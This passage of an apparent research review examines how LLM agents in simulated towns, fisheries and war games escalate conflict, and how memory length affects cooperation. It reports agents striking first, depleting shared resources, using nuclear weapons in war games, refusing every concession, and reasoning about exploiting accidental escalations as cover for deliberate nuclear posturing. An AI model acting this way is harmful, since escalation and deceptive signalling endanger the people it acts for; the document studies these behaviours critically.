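The prompts told the selfish agents to be selfish, so some aggression from them is unsurprising. But they attacked the neighbours they most feared, without waiting for an offence, even though the agents that were kind to everyone were non-violent and would have been safer to rob. An agent playing tit for tat never strikes first, but two agents that each expect an attack both have a reason to do so. This is close to Richardson's suspicion that much apparent aggression is defensive.

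Zhou and colleagues call the pattern "self-purging" and think it helps explain why selfishness fails, but the survival counts don't show this. Selfish agents survived to the end in a quarter of the runs in each setting (one of four with scarce food, two of eight with plentiful food, and one of four with restricted communication), although the researchers report killings in only one setting. Perhaps the killings were too rare to matter, or there were too few runs to detect their effect. It is also unclear whether the victims' relatives or allies ever took revenge.

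### Collapse without a fight

Scarcity can ruin a group even when no agent attacks another. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) showed this with GovSim, a new set of simulations. In one of them, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons, and the remaining fish double by the next month. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can repeat that catch every month. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and grow to 50, which isn't enough for another catch of the same size.

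Most models emptied the lake or destroyed the equivalent resource in the other simulations, and even the best avoided collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. However, the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested still defected in one-off dilemmas.

### Fear of another group

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* tested fear more directly, by making agents believe they were in danger without putting any danger in the town. The researchers randomly split the 25 inhabitants of Smallville into groups of 12 and 13 and ran the town for three simulated days. They repeatedly added sentences to each agent's perceptions and memories about whether it felt strongly threatened by the other group. Some sentences were about physical and economic threats, and others were about threats to its values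 and traditions. Each kind of threat could be present or absent, and the researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times. Another model then classified each logged action as hostile or not.

The results come from Mistral Small and wouldn't carry over to every agent. In early tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either refused to be hostile or showed no hostility.

Hostile acts peaked sharply near the start and then declined unevenly. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts how often an agent acts with hostility in a given hour:

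| Factor | Coefficient | Multiplies the hourly rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to safety | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Threat to values | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| Adjustment when both threats are present | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Hostility in the previous hour | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Friendly contact in the previous hour | −0.46 | 0.63 |
| Time | −0.27 | 0.76 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a one-unit increase in a factor with coefficient b multiplies the expected rate by e^b. The units differ from row to row, so we can't use the table to judge whether, for example, friendly contact matters more than the passage of time.

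Agents that believed they were in physical or economic danger were more hostile. A threat to their values had about half that effect, and almost none if they already believed they were in danger, because the effect of the value threat (0.16) and its interaction with perceived danger (−0.15) nearly cancel. Recent hostility predicted little further hostility, and agents that had just had friendly contact with the other group were less hostile afterwards.

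The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly. They measured how this activity differed between threatening and harmless texts, then added the difference while the model responded to everyday encounters, such as someone standing too close in a queue. Another model rated the responses from 1 (friendly) to 5 (extremely hostile), with 2 as neutral. Pushing the activity towards a threat to safety raised the average from 1.31 to 1.59, so most responses remained peaceful, while pushing it towards hostility raised the average from 1.63 to 4.44. The method may understate the effect of threat, since it can impair the model's understanding of the scene, but the results suggest that this model can register a threat without becoming very hostile.

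### Why 0.04 is not a growth factor

The coefficient for past hostility does not imply that hostility shrinks to 4% of its size every hour, or that it grows by 4% because the multiplier is 1.04.

The coefficient describes a percentage change in the rate the other factors would have produced, not a growth factor. Suppose one unit means one hostile act. If we would otherwise expect one act in the next hour, an extra act now adds about 0.04. If we would expect ten, it adds about 0.4, and if thirty, about 1.2. At thirty, each act would cause more than one other, and the conflict could grow. The same coefficient is therefore compatible with a quarrel that fades or one that spreads, depending on how violent the town already is.

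The coefficient also appears to reflect an agent's own past hostility, not its opponents'. In the stepwise version of Richardson's equations, it is closer to ρ, the persistence of one's own hostility, than to k, the reaction to someone else's. It could therefore miss retaliation by an agent that had been peaceful until someone insulted it. When the researchers added up hostility across the whole town, the coefficient rose to 0.16. That figure should include retaliation between agents, but it also includes the effect of anything else that made a particular hour tense. Neither figure includes replies made in the same hour as the insult.

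Another complication is that the researchers kept the threat in place throughout the three days, and agents in the threat conditions rated it near 7 on a seven-point scale the whole time. In Richardson's terms, the grievances were constant. We would then expect hostility to keep rising or level off, but it fell after the early peak. This is decent evidence against a runaway cascade in this town, though it doesn't give us the growth factor.

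The reason for the decline is unclear. Fear hadn't faded, and the statistical model already accounts for recent friendly contact, so neither seems to explain it. The hostile acts may also have become more serious as they became rarer. The researchers counted them without grading their severity, and their published example is an agent who arrives late to a discussion and loudly denounces the other group. If an assault counted the same as that, the count would not show a shift from denunciations to assaults.

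Agents' bias towards their own group predicted more hostile acts later, but hateful language did not. Hostile acts were in turn followed by slightly more bias in the next hour (a coefficient of 0.02). Pruitt describes this kind of feedback loop in people, but here it was too weak to keep hostility rising over three days.

### Does friendly contact protect?

Friendly contact here means any encounter between members of different groups that the classifier didn't mark as hostile. Each extra unit of friendly contact was associated with 37% less hostility in the next hour (the coefficient of −0.46). For the whole town, the reduction was 26% (a coefficient of −0.30). Nobody programmed the agents to seek friendly contact, and it was about as common under threat as without it.

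Nobody assigned the greetings at random, so an agent that had planned a peaceful afternoon might both greet its neighbours and refrain from attacking them an hour later, even if the greeting had no effect. The statistical model accounts for some agents always being more hostile than others, but not for temporary changes in their plans. A better test would bring some agents together at random and leave others alone.

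In half of a further 160 runs, the researchers gave the two groups homes in separate parts of town. Total hostility fell substantially, even though segregation also reduced friendly contact, presumably because agents who rarely meet have fewer chances to quarrel. The remaining hostility came mostly from the majority in towns with 20 agents in one group and 5 in the other. So contact may calm groups that already live side by side, but mixing hostile groups could still lead to more conflict than keeping them apart.

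### Agents in charge of countries

Hostility has risen more readily in simulations where agents act for governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations and had one language model run all of them for 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way, the newest being versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All the moves took effect at once, and a separate model summarised the consequences for the next day.

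Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. Most of the models escalated even from the neutral start, so a conflict didn't need a first offence. The nations tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases one launched a nuclear attack. The neutral start wasn't entirely free of grievances, though, because the researchers had described some nations as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to keep it.

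An arms race like this resembles the ones Richardson's equations describe, but Smith's warning about historical arms races applies here too, since each nation may have armed for its own reasons. Rivera and colleagues also found that escalation could be sudden and hard to predict, which a smooth exponential curve doesn't explain. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a starting point for later work.

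### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored each action, with 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 for full nuclear war. The players saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

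At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Players could also choose from eight concessions, but none ever did. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves where the opponent's next turn was visible. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of these moves, and after only 18% of those that actually used nuclear weapons. In some of the remaining cases, opponents may have just repeated their last move, but Payne reports that they typically escalated.

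The rules rewarded this behaviour. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The prompts also encouraged boldness. A rising power, for example, was told that its opportunity might not come again. The refusal to concede may therefore not be a basic trait of the models.

Still, the same rules and the same scenario led to very different results depending on who played. These are three games from a scenario in which one side tests the other's alliances:

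| Players | Highest level reached | Turns played |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |

Each row is a single game, so the exact levels could easily change in a repeat. In the last game, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, yet neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

GPT-5.2 was much less restrained when it faced a deadline. Its median highest level per game was 175 in scenarios without a deadline and 900 in those with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. However, the difference is consistent with the incentive to escalate in a known last round, since nobody can retaliate afterward.

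GPT-5.2's restraint didn't calm its opponents in the nuclear game. Without a deadline, it lost every game against the other two models, which learned that they could safely escalate against it. Richardson's equations and the behaviour of the Grok agents in the mixed world would both suggest that restraint calms opponents. One likely reason for the difference is that the nuclear game rewards a player for escalating further than its opponent, so a player can gain by escalating when its opponent holds back.

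Recognising a spiral wasn't always enough to stop it. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. In another, it described the situation as an extremely dangerous spiral but still chose a large nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would teach rivals everywhere that pressure worked.

### Escalation by accident

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The player learned that this had been an accident, but the opponent saw only the more aggressive action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

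Accidents in the nuclear game were a kind of noise that only made things worse, whereas a slip between tit-for-tat players can sometimes restore peace.

A player could have used its next public statement to say that the move was unintended, but in the reasoning Payne quotes, players mostly considered how to exploit accidents. After its own accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now see it as unpredictable, and saw this as an opportunity. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains. Claude wrote that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, though on another occasion it worried that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often players exploited accidents or tried to explain them.

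Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in deadline games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases were accidents in which GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) and an expanded nuclear campaign (725), and the program raised both to full nuclear war (1,000). Both accidents happened on the last turn, so Gemini could not respond. They show that one mistake can do enormous harm without a cascade if the parties are already near the top of the escalation ladder.

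The accidents are also a good way to measure retaliation. The program raises moves at random, so one could compare an opponent's next move after an accident with its next move after the same choice went through unchanged. The difference would show how much the extra provocation alone increases hostility, which is what k represents in Richardson's equations. Payne has published the full results online. With accident rates of 5–15%, the 268 nuclear moves should include roughly 13 to 40 accidents, which might be enough for a rough estimate.

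## How does memory keep a quarrel alive, and does forgetting end it?

An agent has access to its past only through text in its prompt, so experimenters can shorten its memory far more easily than a person's. Doing so should lower ρ, the persistence of hostility in Richardson's equations. In repeated games between language model agents, shortening the record of earlier rounds has often restored cooperation, but removing the record entirely has usually destroyed cooperation.

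### Transcripts and searchable stores

In a repeated game, the program usually pastes the last few rounds into the prompt, one line per round, with both players' moves and points. With a history length of five, a defection six rounds ago is no longer in the prompt. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) kept a separate record for each opponent, so a defector that moved away and came back still had its old record.

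A simulated town produces too many events to give an agent the full transcript, so developers store them and retrieve a few for each decision. The agents in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), who manage a fishery together, recall ten entries chosen by recency and the current phase of the simulation. One elected leader's memories are about quotas and agreements, such as a limit of 5 tons of fish per person, so even a very small memory doesn't have to consist of offences.

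Smallville has a more elaborate search. Park and colleagues give every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory, so it falls by 0.5% an hour. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program saves the memory. Tidying a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales each of the three so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds them up, and fills the available space in the prompt with the highest-scoring memories.

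### How an old theft outranks a recent compliment

Suppose a neighbour who robbed an agent a week ago and complimented it two hours ago now meets it again. The agent rated the theft 9 and the compliment 2, and its memories' ratings range from 1 to 10. Both memories have a relevance of 0.8, and the agent's least recently retrieved memory was last retrieved two weeks ago. These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic follows the formula.

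| | Theft | Compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since last retrieved | 168 | 2 |
| Recency before rescaling | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Recency | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Importance | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Score** | **1.99** | **1.90** |

The theft narrowly wins. If it had gone unretrieved for about eight and a half days instead of seven, the compliment would have come first. But retrieving the theft resets its clock. A day later, its recency is 0.86, whereas it would have been 0.26 if nothing had brought it up. An agent that meets the thief every day could therefore remember the theft indefinitely, while an agent that never meets the thief would gradually lose it. (If the prompt has room for both memories, the compliment benefits in the same way, and the order matters much less.)

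Faster decay would change little in a short simulation. In a two-day run, doubling the hourly loss to 1% would lower the recency of a day-old memory only from 0.47 to 0.44, because the rescaling always stretches the scores to span 0 to 1. A developer who wants agents to rely less on old memories would do better to give recency more weight in the sum. Decay also affects only whether the memory of the theft reaches the prompt, and its wording there is the same as on the first day.

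Smallville's agents also draw conclusions from their memories. When the importance ratings of an agent's recent events add up to more than 150, the program asks the model for broad questions that the agent's latest 100 memories could answer, then saves the answers as new memories. This happened two or three times a day. A theft rated 9 counts as much towards the threshold as nine trivial events, so an agent in a feud would draw conclusions more often. It might conclude that its neighbour can't be trusted. The program would save that conclusion with a new date and its own rating, and the conclusion could outlast the memories it was based on.

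### Giving bad memories extra weight

This formula treats an insult and a compliment of equal importance alike. People tend to remember insults longer, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes a student experiment that builds this bias into an agent. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and their moody manager, Bernard, sometimes picks fights. Maeve has the standard memory. For Dolores, the program adds a fourth term to the score, which rates the memory's emotional charge from 0 to 1 and multiplies that rating by 1.5 if the memory is negative.

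In the example above, suppose the theft had a charge of 0.9 and the compliment 0.3. Their scores would become 3.34 and 2.20. Recency can never make up a gap that wide, so the theft would still rank above the compliment no matter how old it got.

Van Duijn and colleagues write that the bias measurably changes behaviour, but they give no figures, so for now this is more a good idea for an experiment than a result. The extra term also favours happy memories over neutral ones, so any difference between Dolores and Maeve might come from emotional memory in general rather than from the 1.5 multiplier. The design needs a third barista with the extra term but without the multiplier to separate the two effects. Running the baristas in separate cafés would also help, since Dolores's behaviour could affect Maeve's.

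### Longer histories, less cooperation

The evidence on transcripts is much better. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in four social dilemmas, with each model playing against copies of itself. The agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. They told the agents that the chance of another round was 99%, and asked them to maximise their long-run total and write out their reasoning before each move.

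One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each point a player contributes becomes 1.5 points split equally among three players, so the contributor gets only half a point back. The trust game resembles the prisoner's dilemma and gives each player 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, and the player who claimed it also takes two points from the other. Cooperating means claiming 5.

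The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for five of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
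| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues found that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations, which they call "memory cursed". They call the other ten immune, meaning cooperation stayed at 95% or more. This roughly holds for histories of two rounds or longer, though cooperation dipped to 90% in one of the ten.

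The 18 declines vary greatly in size. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell only three percentage points when the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. In 11 of the 18, though, cooperation with 80 rounds visible was less than a quarter of what it was with two. These include GPT-OSS-20B's fall in the prisoner's dilemma, from 92.1% to 20.6%. Most of that fall came between three rounds (84.9%) and five (36.2%), so the history doesn't have to be very long to reduce cooperation sharply.

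In the explanation Liu and colleagues propose, a stray defection provokes retaliation. If the agents see only two rounds, both acts soon drop out of the prompt. If they see 80, both stay there for 80 rounds, and every further retaliation adds to them. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, which responds only to the last move, these agents respond to a growing record of defections. This would also explain why results varied more between runs when histories were long. With two rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout-17B contributed in 82.6% of its public goods moves, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs. With 80, the average was 45.8% and the standard deviation 24 points, as we would expect if accidents early in a run decided how it went. Three runs are too few to be sure.

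### Which models, and how many rounds?

All seven models are small or mid-sized open ones, well behind today's best, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But we can't assume bigger models are safe. Cooperation collapsed in three of the four games for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the seven. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated every time once it could see a single past round.

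The length of the games is also unclear. Liu and colleagues describe 500-round games, but also say that each game continued with a probability of 0.99 after every round, up to a maximum of 500. If the program did end games at random in this way, the average game would have lasted about 99 rounds, and fewer than 1% would have reached the maximum. More than half would have ended before an agent with a history length of 80 had 80 past rounds to consider.

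Every run probably lasted 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues count 378,000 pieces of written reasoning, which is exactly 7 models × 4 games × 9 history lengths × 3 runs × 500 rounds, and they quote one from round 500. If every run was that long, the prompt misled agents about when the game might end. But it misled them in the same way at every history length, so this can't explain the decline.

### Agents with no history mostly defect

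Keeping no records is a poor remedy for any trouble that long ones cause. Without a history, no model cooperated in more than 14.5% of its moves in the trust game, and six of the seven contributed in 11% or fewer of theirs in the public goods game. The models cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, but most still defected more often than they cooperated. With one round of history, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

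*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* gives a theoretical reason why complete forgetting removes the deterrent against defection along with the grudge. A player that remembers nothing can only follow an unconditional strategy, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. It can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so its partner has nothing to gain by behaving well.

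At first sight, Hishiki and colleagues found the opposite. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat surface, gave them personalities, and let them move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. These are the percentages of cooperation for each number of remembered encounters per opponent:

| Remembered encounters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With personalities | 90 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
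| Without personalities | 96 | 83 | 75 | 51 |

But the agents with "no memory" could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, so their situation was closer to a history length of one in the other experiment than to zero. On this reading, agents in both studies cooperate well when they know a little about each other's recent conduct and often do worse when they know more.

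The fall from 90% to 26% is still remarkable for a single remembered encounter. The program flipped 3% of moves at random, so the agents always had some undeserved defections to remember. Giving the agents personalities made matters much worse, and Hishiki and colleagues suggest that disagreeable or anxious agents started the distrust that memory then preserved. The version without personalities had only three runs and the other had ten, but the gap is large. A longer memory seems to do more harm when agents have more to hold against each other.

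### Do these agents hold grudges?

The label "grudge-holders", which Liu and colleagues give to agents with a history length of 80, doesn't fit their own analysis of the agents' written reasoning very well. They counted words associated with suspicion, such as "betray", "risk" and "punish", and with cooperation, such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". As the history grew from two rounds to 80, suspicious words in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning fell from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand, while cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. In each of the other four models they analysed this way, the frequency of suspicious words changed by no more than 7%, while cooperative words became rarer.

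In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B reasoned differently depending on how many past rounds it could see. With two rounds visible, it switched to cooperation after a defection to try to break the pattern. With 80 visible, in round 256, it reasoned that the other player consistently defected, so it should keep defecting too. Its reasoning showed no sign of revenge as a motive. Its partner was the same model with the same long record and probably reasoned the same way, so each treated the other's defection as settled. A peace offer might have worked, but nothing in the record gave either player a reason to try one.

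Hishiki and colleagues had another model rate agents' sentences about the past from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 when agents remembered no encounters to −0.24 when they remembered three. They also report that agents cited past defections more often. The average could have fallen because agents wrote fewer hopeful sentences or because they wrote more bitter ones. The researchers found a similar decline in the first 30 steps and conclude that the model has a built-in tendency to read longer memories negatively. But 30 steps may be long enough for groups with longer memories to have had worse experiences, in which case their agents were describing what happened.

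Word counts have the same problem with cause and effect. Liu and colleagues also compared forward-looking words with backward-looking ones. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking words made up 50% of the total in the immune combinations and 34% in the others. But the forward-looking list includes phrases about maintaining and continuing cooperation, which an agent would naturally use when its partner is already cooperating, so the higher share may be partly a result of cooperation rather than a cause.

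### Short memories against long ones

To see which agents drive the breakdown, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. They used the trust game and five of the models.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Short-memory agent in a mixed pair | Long-memory agent in a mixed pair | Both see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
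| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 32.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2 | 32.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

In every pair that matched a long-memory agent with a forgetful one, the long-memory agent cooperated less than its partner, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both agents played the same game, so the difference must come from how much of it each could see. In four of the five models, the long-memory agent cooperated slightly more with a forgetful partner than with another long-memory agent, but the forgetful agent repeatedly offered cooperation that its partner didn't return.

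Liu and colleagues also gave agents in the three-player public goods game different memory lengths and concluded that a single long-memory agent makes the others cooperate less. That is true of GPT-OSS-20B, whose groups fell from 47% cooperation to 28% when one of three short-memory agents got a long memory. But Llama-4-Scout-17B's mixed groups cooperated slightly more than its groups with only short-memory agents.

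### Replacing the record

A long history also makes a long prompt, and models sometimes handle long prompts badly. Liu and colleagues ruled this out as the main cause with a clever test in the trust game. They always showed the agents 80 rounds, but kept only the most recent ones real and filled the rest with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table compares cooperation under three kinds of history:

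| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

The prompts in the last two columns are equally long, so the difference comes from their content. The effect fades as real history returns, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout-17B fell back to 11.6%. In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented histories with roughly the original mix of high and low claims. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 3.1% of its moves with this mix and 41.8% with a purely cooperative past.

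Every model cooperated more when given 78 invented rounds of good conduct than with a short memory alone, in some cases nearly twice as much. So a longer record of good conduct does more to support cooperation, just as a longer record of defections does more to prevent it. Older simulations with programmed players also suggest that a long memory can help cooperation. In *Prisoner's dilemma game model Based on historical strategy information*, longer and more heavily weighted memories raised cooperation because players changed their strategies less often and clusters of cooperators had time to grow.

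But inventing a happy past to end a quarrel would also make agents trust partners who had recently robbed them.

### Writing out reasons

When Liu and colleagues repeated their games without asking for written reasoning, the agents cooperated far more in several cases. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every move of the trust game when it answered directly and in 6.9% of moves when it reasoned first. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 85.2% with direct answers to 8.0% with reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

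These are the worst cases for each model. Across all 28 combinations with 80 rounds visible, cooperation was lower with written reasoning in 17, higher in four and the same in seven. Reasoning clearly helped Gemma-3-12B cooperate in the public goods game, where it contributed in 53% of its moves after reasoning and in none when it answered directly.

Some of the apparent forgiveness without reasoning may also be indifference. An agent that gives the same answer regardless of its history won't continue a feud, but it can't respond to exploitation either. When answering directly, Gemma-3-12B contributed in 79% of its public goods moves with three rounds visible, and in none with two or five. There is no obvious strategic reason for this, so it may be an error in the data or an accident of the prompt.

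### Training an agent to look ahead

If agents defect because they have stopped thinking about the future, training them to think about it should help. Liu and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games. They collected its reasoning from the public goods game, used another model to pick the most forward-looking examples, and trained Mistral on 1,751 of them. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

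The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not their moves, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate and copied the reasoning style without relying on it. Liu and colleagues reply that the training carried over to games with different rules. The traveler's dilemma is the most convincing case, because its cooperative move has a different label from the one in the training examples. It was also the least reliable case, with 12% to 25% of runs still collapsing into defection at some history lengths.

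The more important gap is that the reported games are between copies of the trained model, and an agent that always cooperates does very well against itself. We would need to see the model play a persistent defector to know whether it had learned to end feuds or just to tolerate any defection.

### People do best with a short record too

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test on 368 university students. They played the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight for at least 150 rounds and were anonymously re-paired each round. Before each move, the screen showed each student between zero and four of their most recent rounds with that partner. Because students couldn't identify their partners, anything else they remembered was of little use.

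Without any record, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two rounds, and significantly lower when they saw four.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak with two opposing effects. In their model, a student who cooperates conditionally does so with probability

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

where L is the number of rounds shown and n is the number in which the partner cooperated. The fitted values are α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30. If the partner has always cooperated, the first factor is 1, and the probability rises from 91% with two rounds shown to 99% with four. A longer clean record makes people less tempted to cheat. If the partner cooperated in only half the rounds, the probability drops from 80% with two rounds to 76% with four, because past defections weigh more heavily than past cooperation and a longer record contains more of both. Students who saw only one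 round were also more likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection than those who saw more.

Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this experiment as evidence that people with long memories succumb to grudges. Four rounds is not a long memory, and cooperation eventually passed 50% in every group that saw any history. No group of students had a collapse in cooperation close to GPT-OSS-20B's. In both experiments, some record was far better than none, and lengthening a clean record had the opposite effect from lengthening a tainted one.

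### Windows, decay, summaries and selective forgetting

The experiments on agents described here mostly tested forgetting with a fixed window, which drops everything older than a certain number of rounds. This often works, but a short window can make a habit look like a slip. If a partner defects once every ten rounds, an agent that sees only the last two rounds never sees more than one defection at a time, so each looks like the first, whereas an agent that sees 40 rounds sees four. The best length also varies. Five rounds suited GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game, where it cooperated 98.7% of the time, but were far too many for GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma. If agents in a town remembered a fixed number of events, a busy morning could push out yesterday's theft, while in a quiet week the theft would stay.

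Gradual decay is closer to what ρ represents. Park and colleagues built a version of it into Smallville, but they did so to make behaviour believable and didn't test its effect on feuds. In their version, a grievance that keeps coming up also doesn't fade. A simple change would be to measure a memory's age from the event itself, so that meeting the thief no longer renewed the memory of the theft. Even then, the agent's stored conclusions about the thief would have to fade too. In the town Akkil and colleagues built, the program copied a list of bad relationships into every prompt, and letting the record of events decay would not have changed that list.

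A summary could replace 80 lines of moves with a sentence or two, but its effect would depend heavily on what it said. With 80 rounds of the public goods game in view, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B noted that some players had deviated but that most rounds were cooperative, and it kept contributing. Gemma-3-12B reduced its trust game to a partner who always defected, and it kept defecting. A summary that recorded who had tried to make peace, or which defections were accidents, might have helped Gemma and its partner, but a transcript of moves doesn't contain that information.

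Selective forgetting would remove some offences and keep the rest, for example by deleting a theft once the thief had paid the money back. Liu and colleagues leave both selective forgetting and summaries to future work. Their invented histories come closest to a test, but these added false kindnesses as well as removing real offences. A fairer test would delete settled defections without inventing anything. It would also include some partners who defect on purpose, since an agent that forgets too readily is easy to exploit. Someone would also have to decide when a quarrel is settled, and the thief and the victim may disagree.

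## How does a quarrel between two agents draw in others?

Even if a thief and its victim both forget a theft, a neighbour who heard about it may remember. That neighbour might refuse to deal with the thief because it believes the report, start stealing too because it sees that stealing works, or take sides. On the first evening in the Grok world, Anchor threatened Flora with a town-wide bounty, in effect offering to pay the other eight agents to join Anchor's side.

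### The same temperaments in a larger group

The two-party model extends easily to bystanders. Suppose one agent in a group of N commits a unit of hostility. As before, the agent carries over a share ρ of it to the next step, and its opponent reacts with k. Now each of the other N − 2 agents also reacts a little, with r. If the agents that bystanders turn on respond in the same way, the group's total hostility changes at every step by

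growth factor = ρ + k + (N − 2)r

The values below are illustrative, with ρ = 0.5, k = 0.3 and r = 0.02.

| Agents | Growth factor | Total hostility per initial unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 12 | 1.00 | no limit |
| 13 | 1.02 | no limit |
| 25 | 1.26 | no limit |

Two agents with these temperaments would soon drop a quarrel. Ten would take much longer to drop it, and among thirteen the quarrel would keep growing, even though the individual agents are no more hot-tempered. A developer who tested such agents only in pairs would wrongly conclude that they were safe in a town.

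The number of agents who hear about a quarrel matters more than the number in the population. In a large town, most agents may never hear about a particular theft, so their r is zero. A public message board could make every agent a bystander. Bystanders can also calm a quarrel, which makes r negative. If r is −0.02, the factor for ten agents falls to 0.64.

### How RepuNet spreads a reputation

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), built a system called RepuNet, in which agents judge one another and pass their judgments on. After two agents meet, it works like this:

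1. Each agent describes the other's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1, taking its previous opinion into account. It also updates its view of its own reputation.
2. Each decides whether to keep the other as a future partner.
3. Each decides whether to gossip about the other and, if so, chooses a listener from its contacts.
4. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. It considers the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unreliable.
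5. The listener updates its opinion of the absent agent and can cut its tie with that agent.

The language model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, without a fixed formula. Gossip can end a tie but can't create one, because two agents have to meet first.

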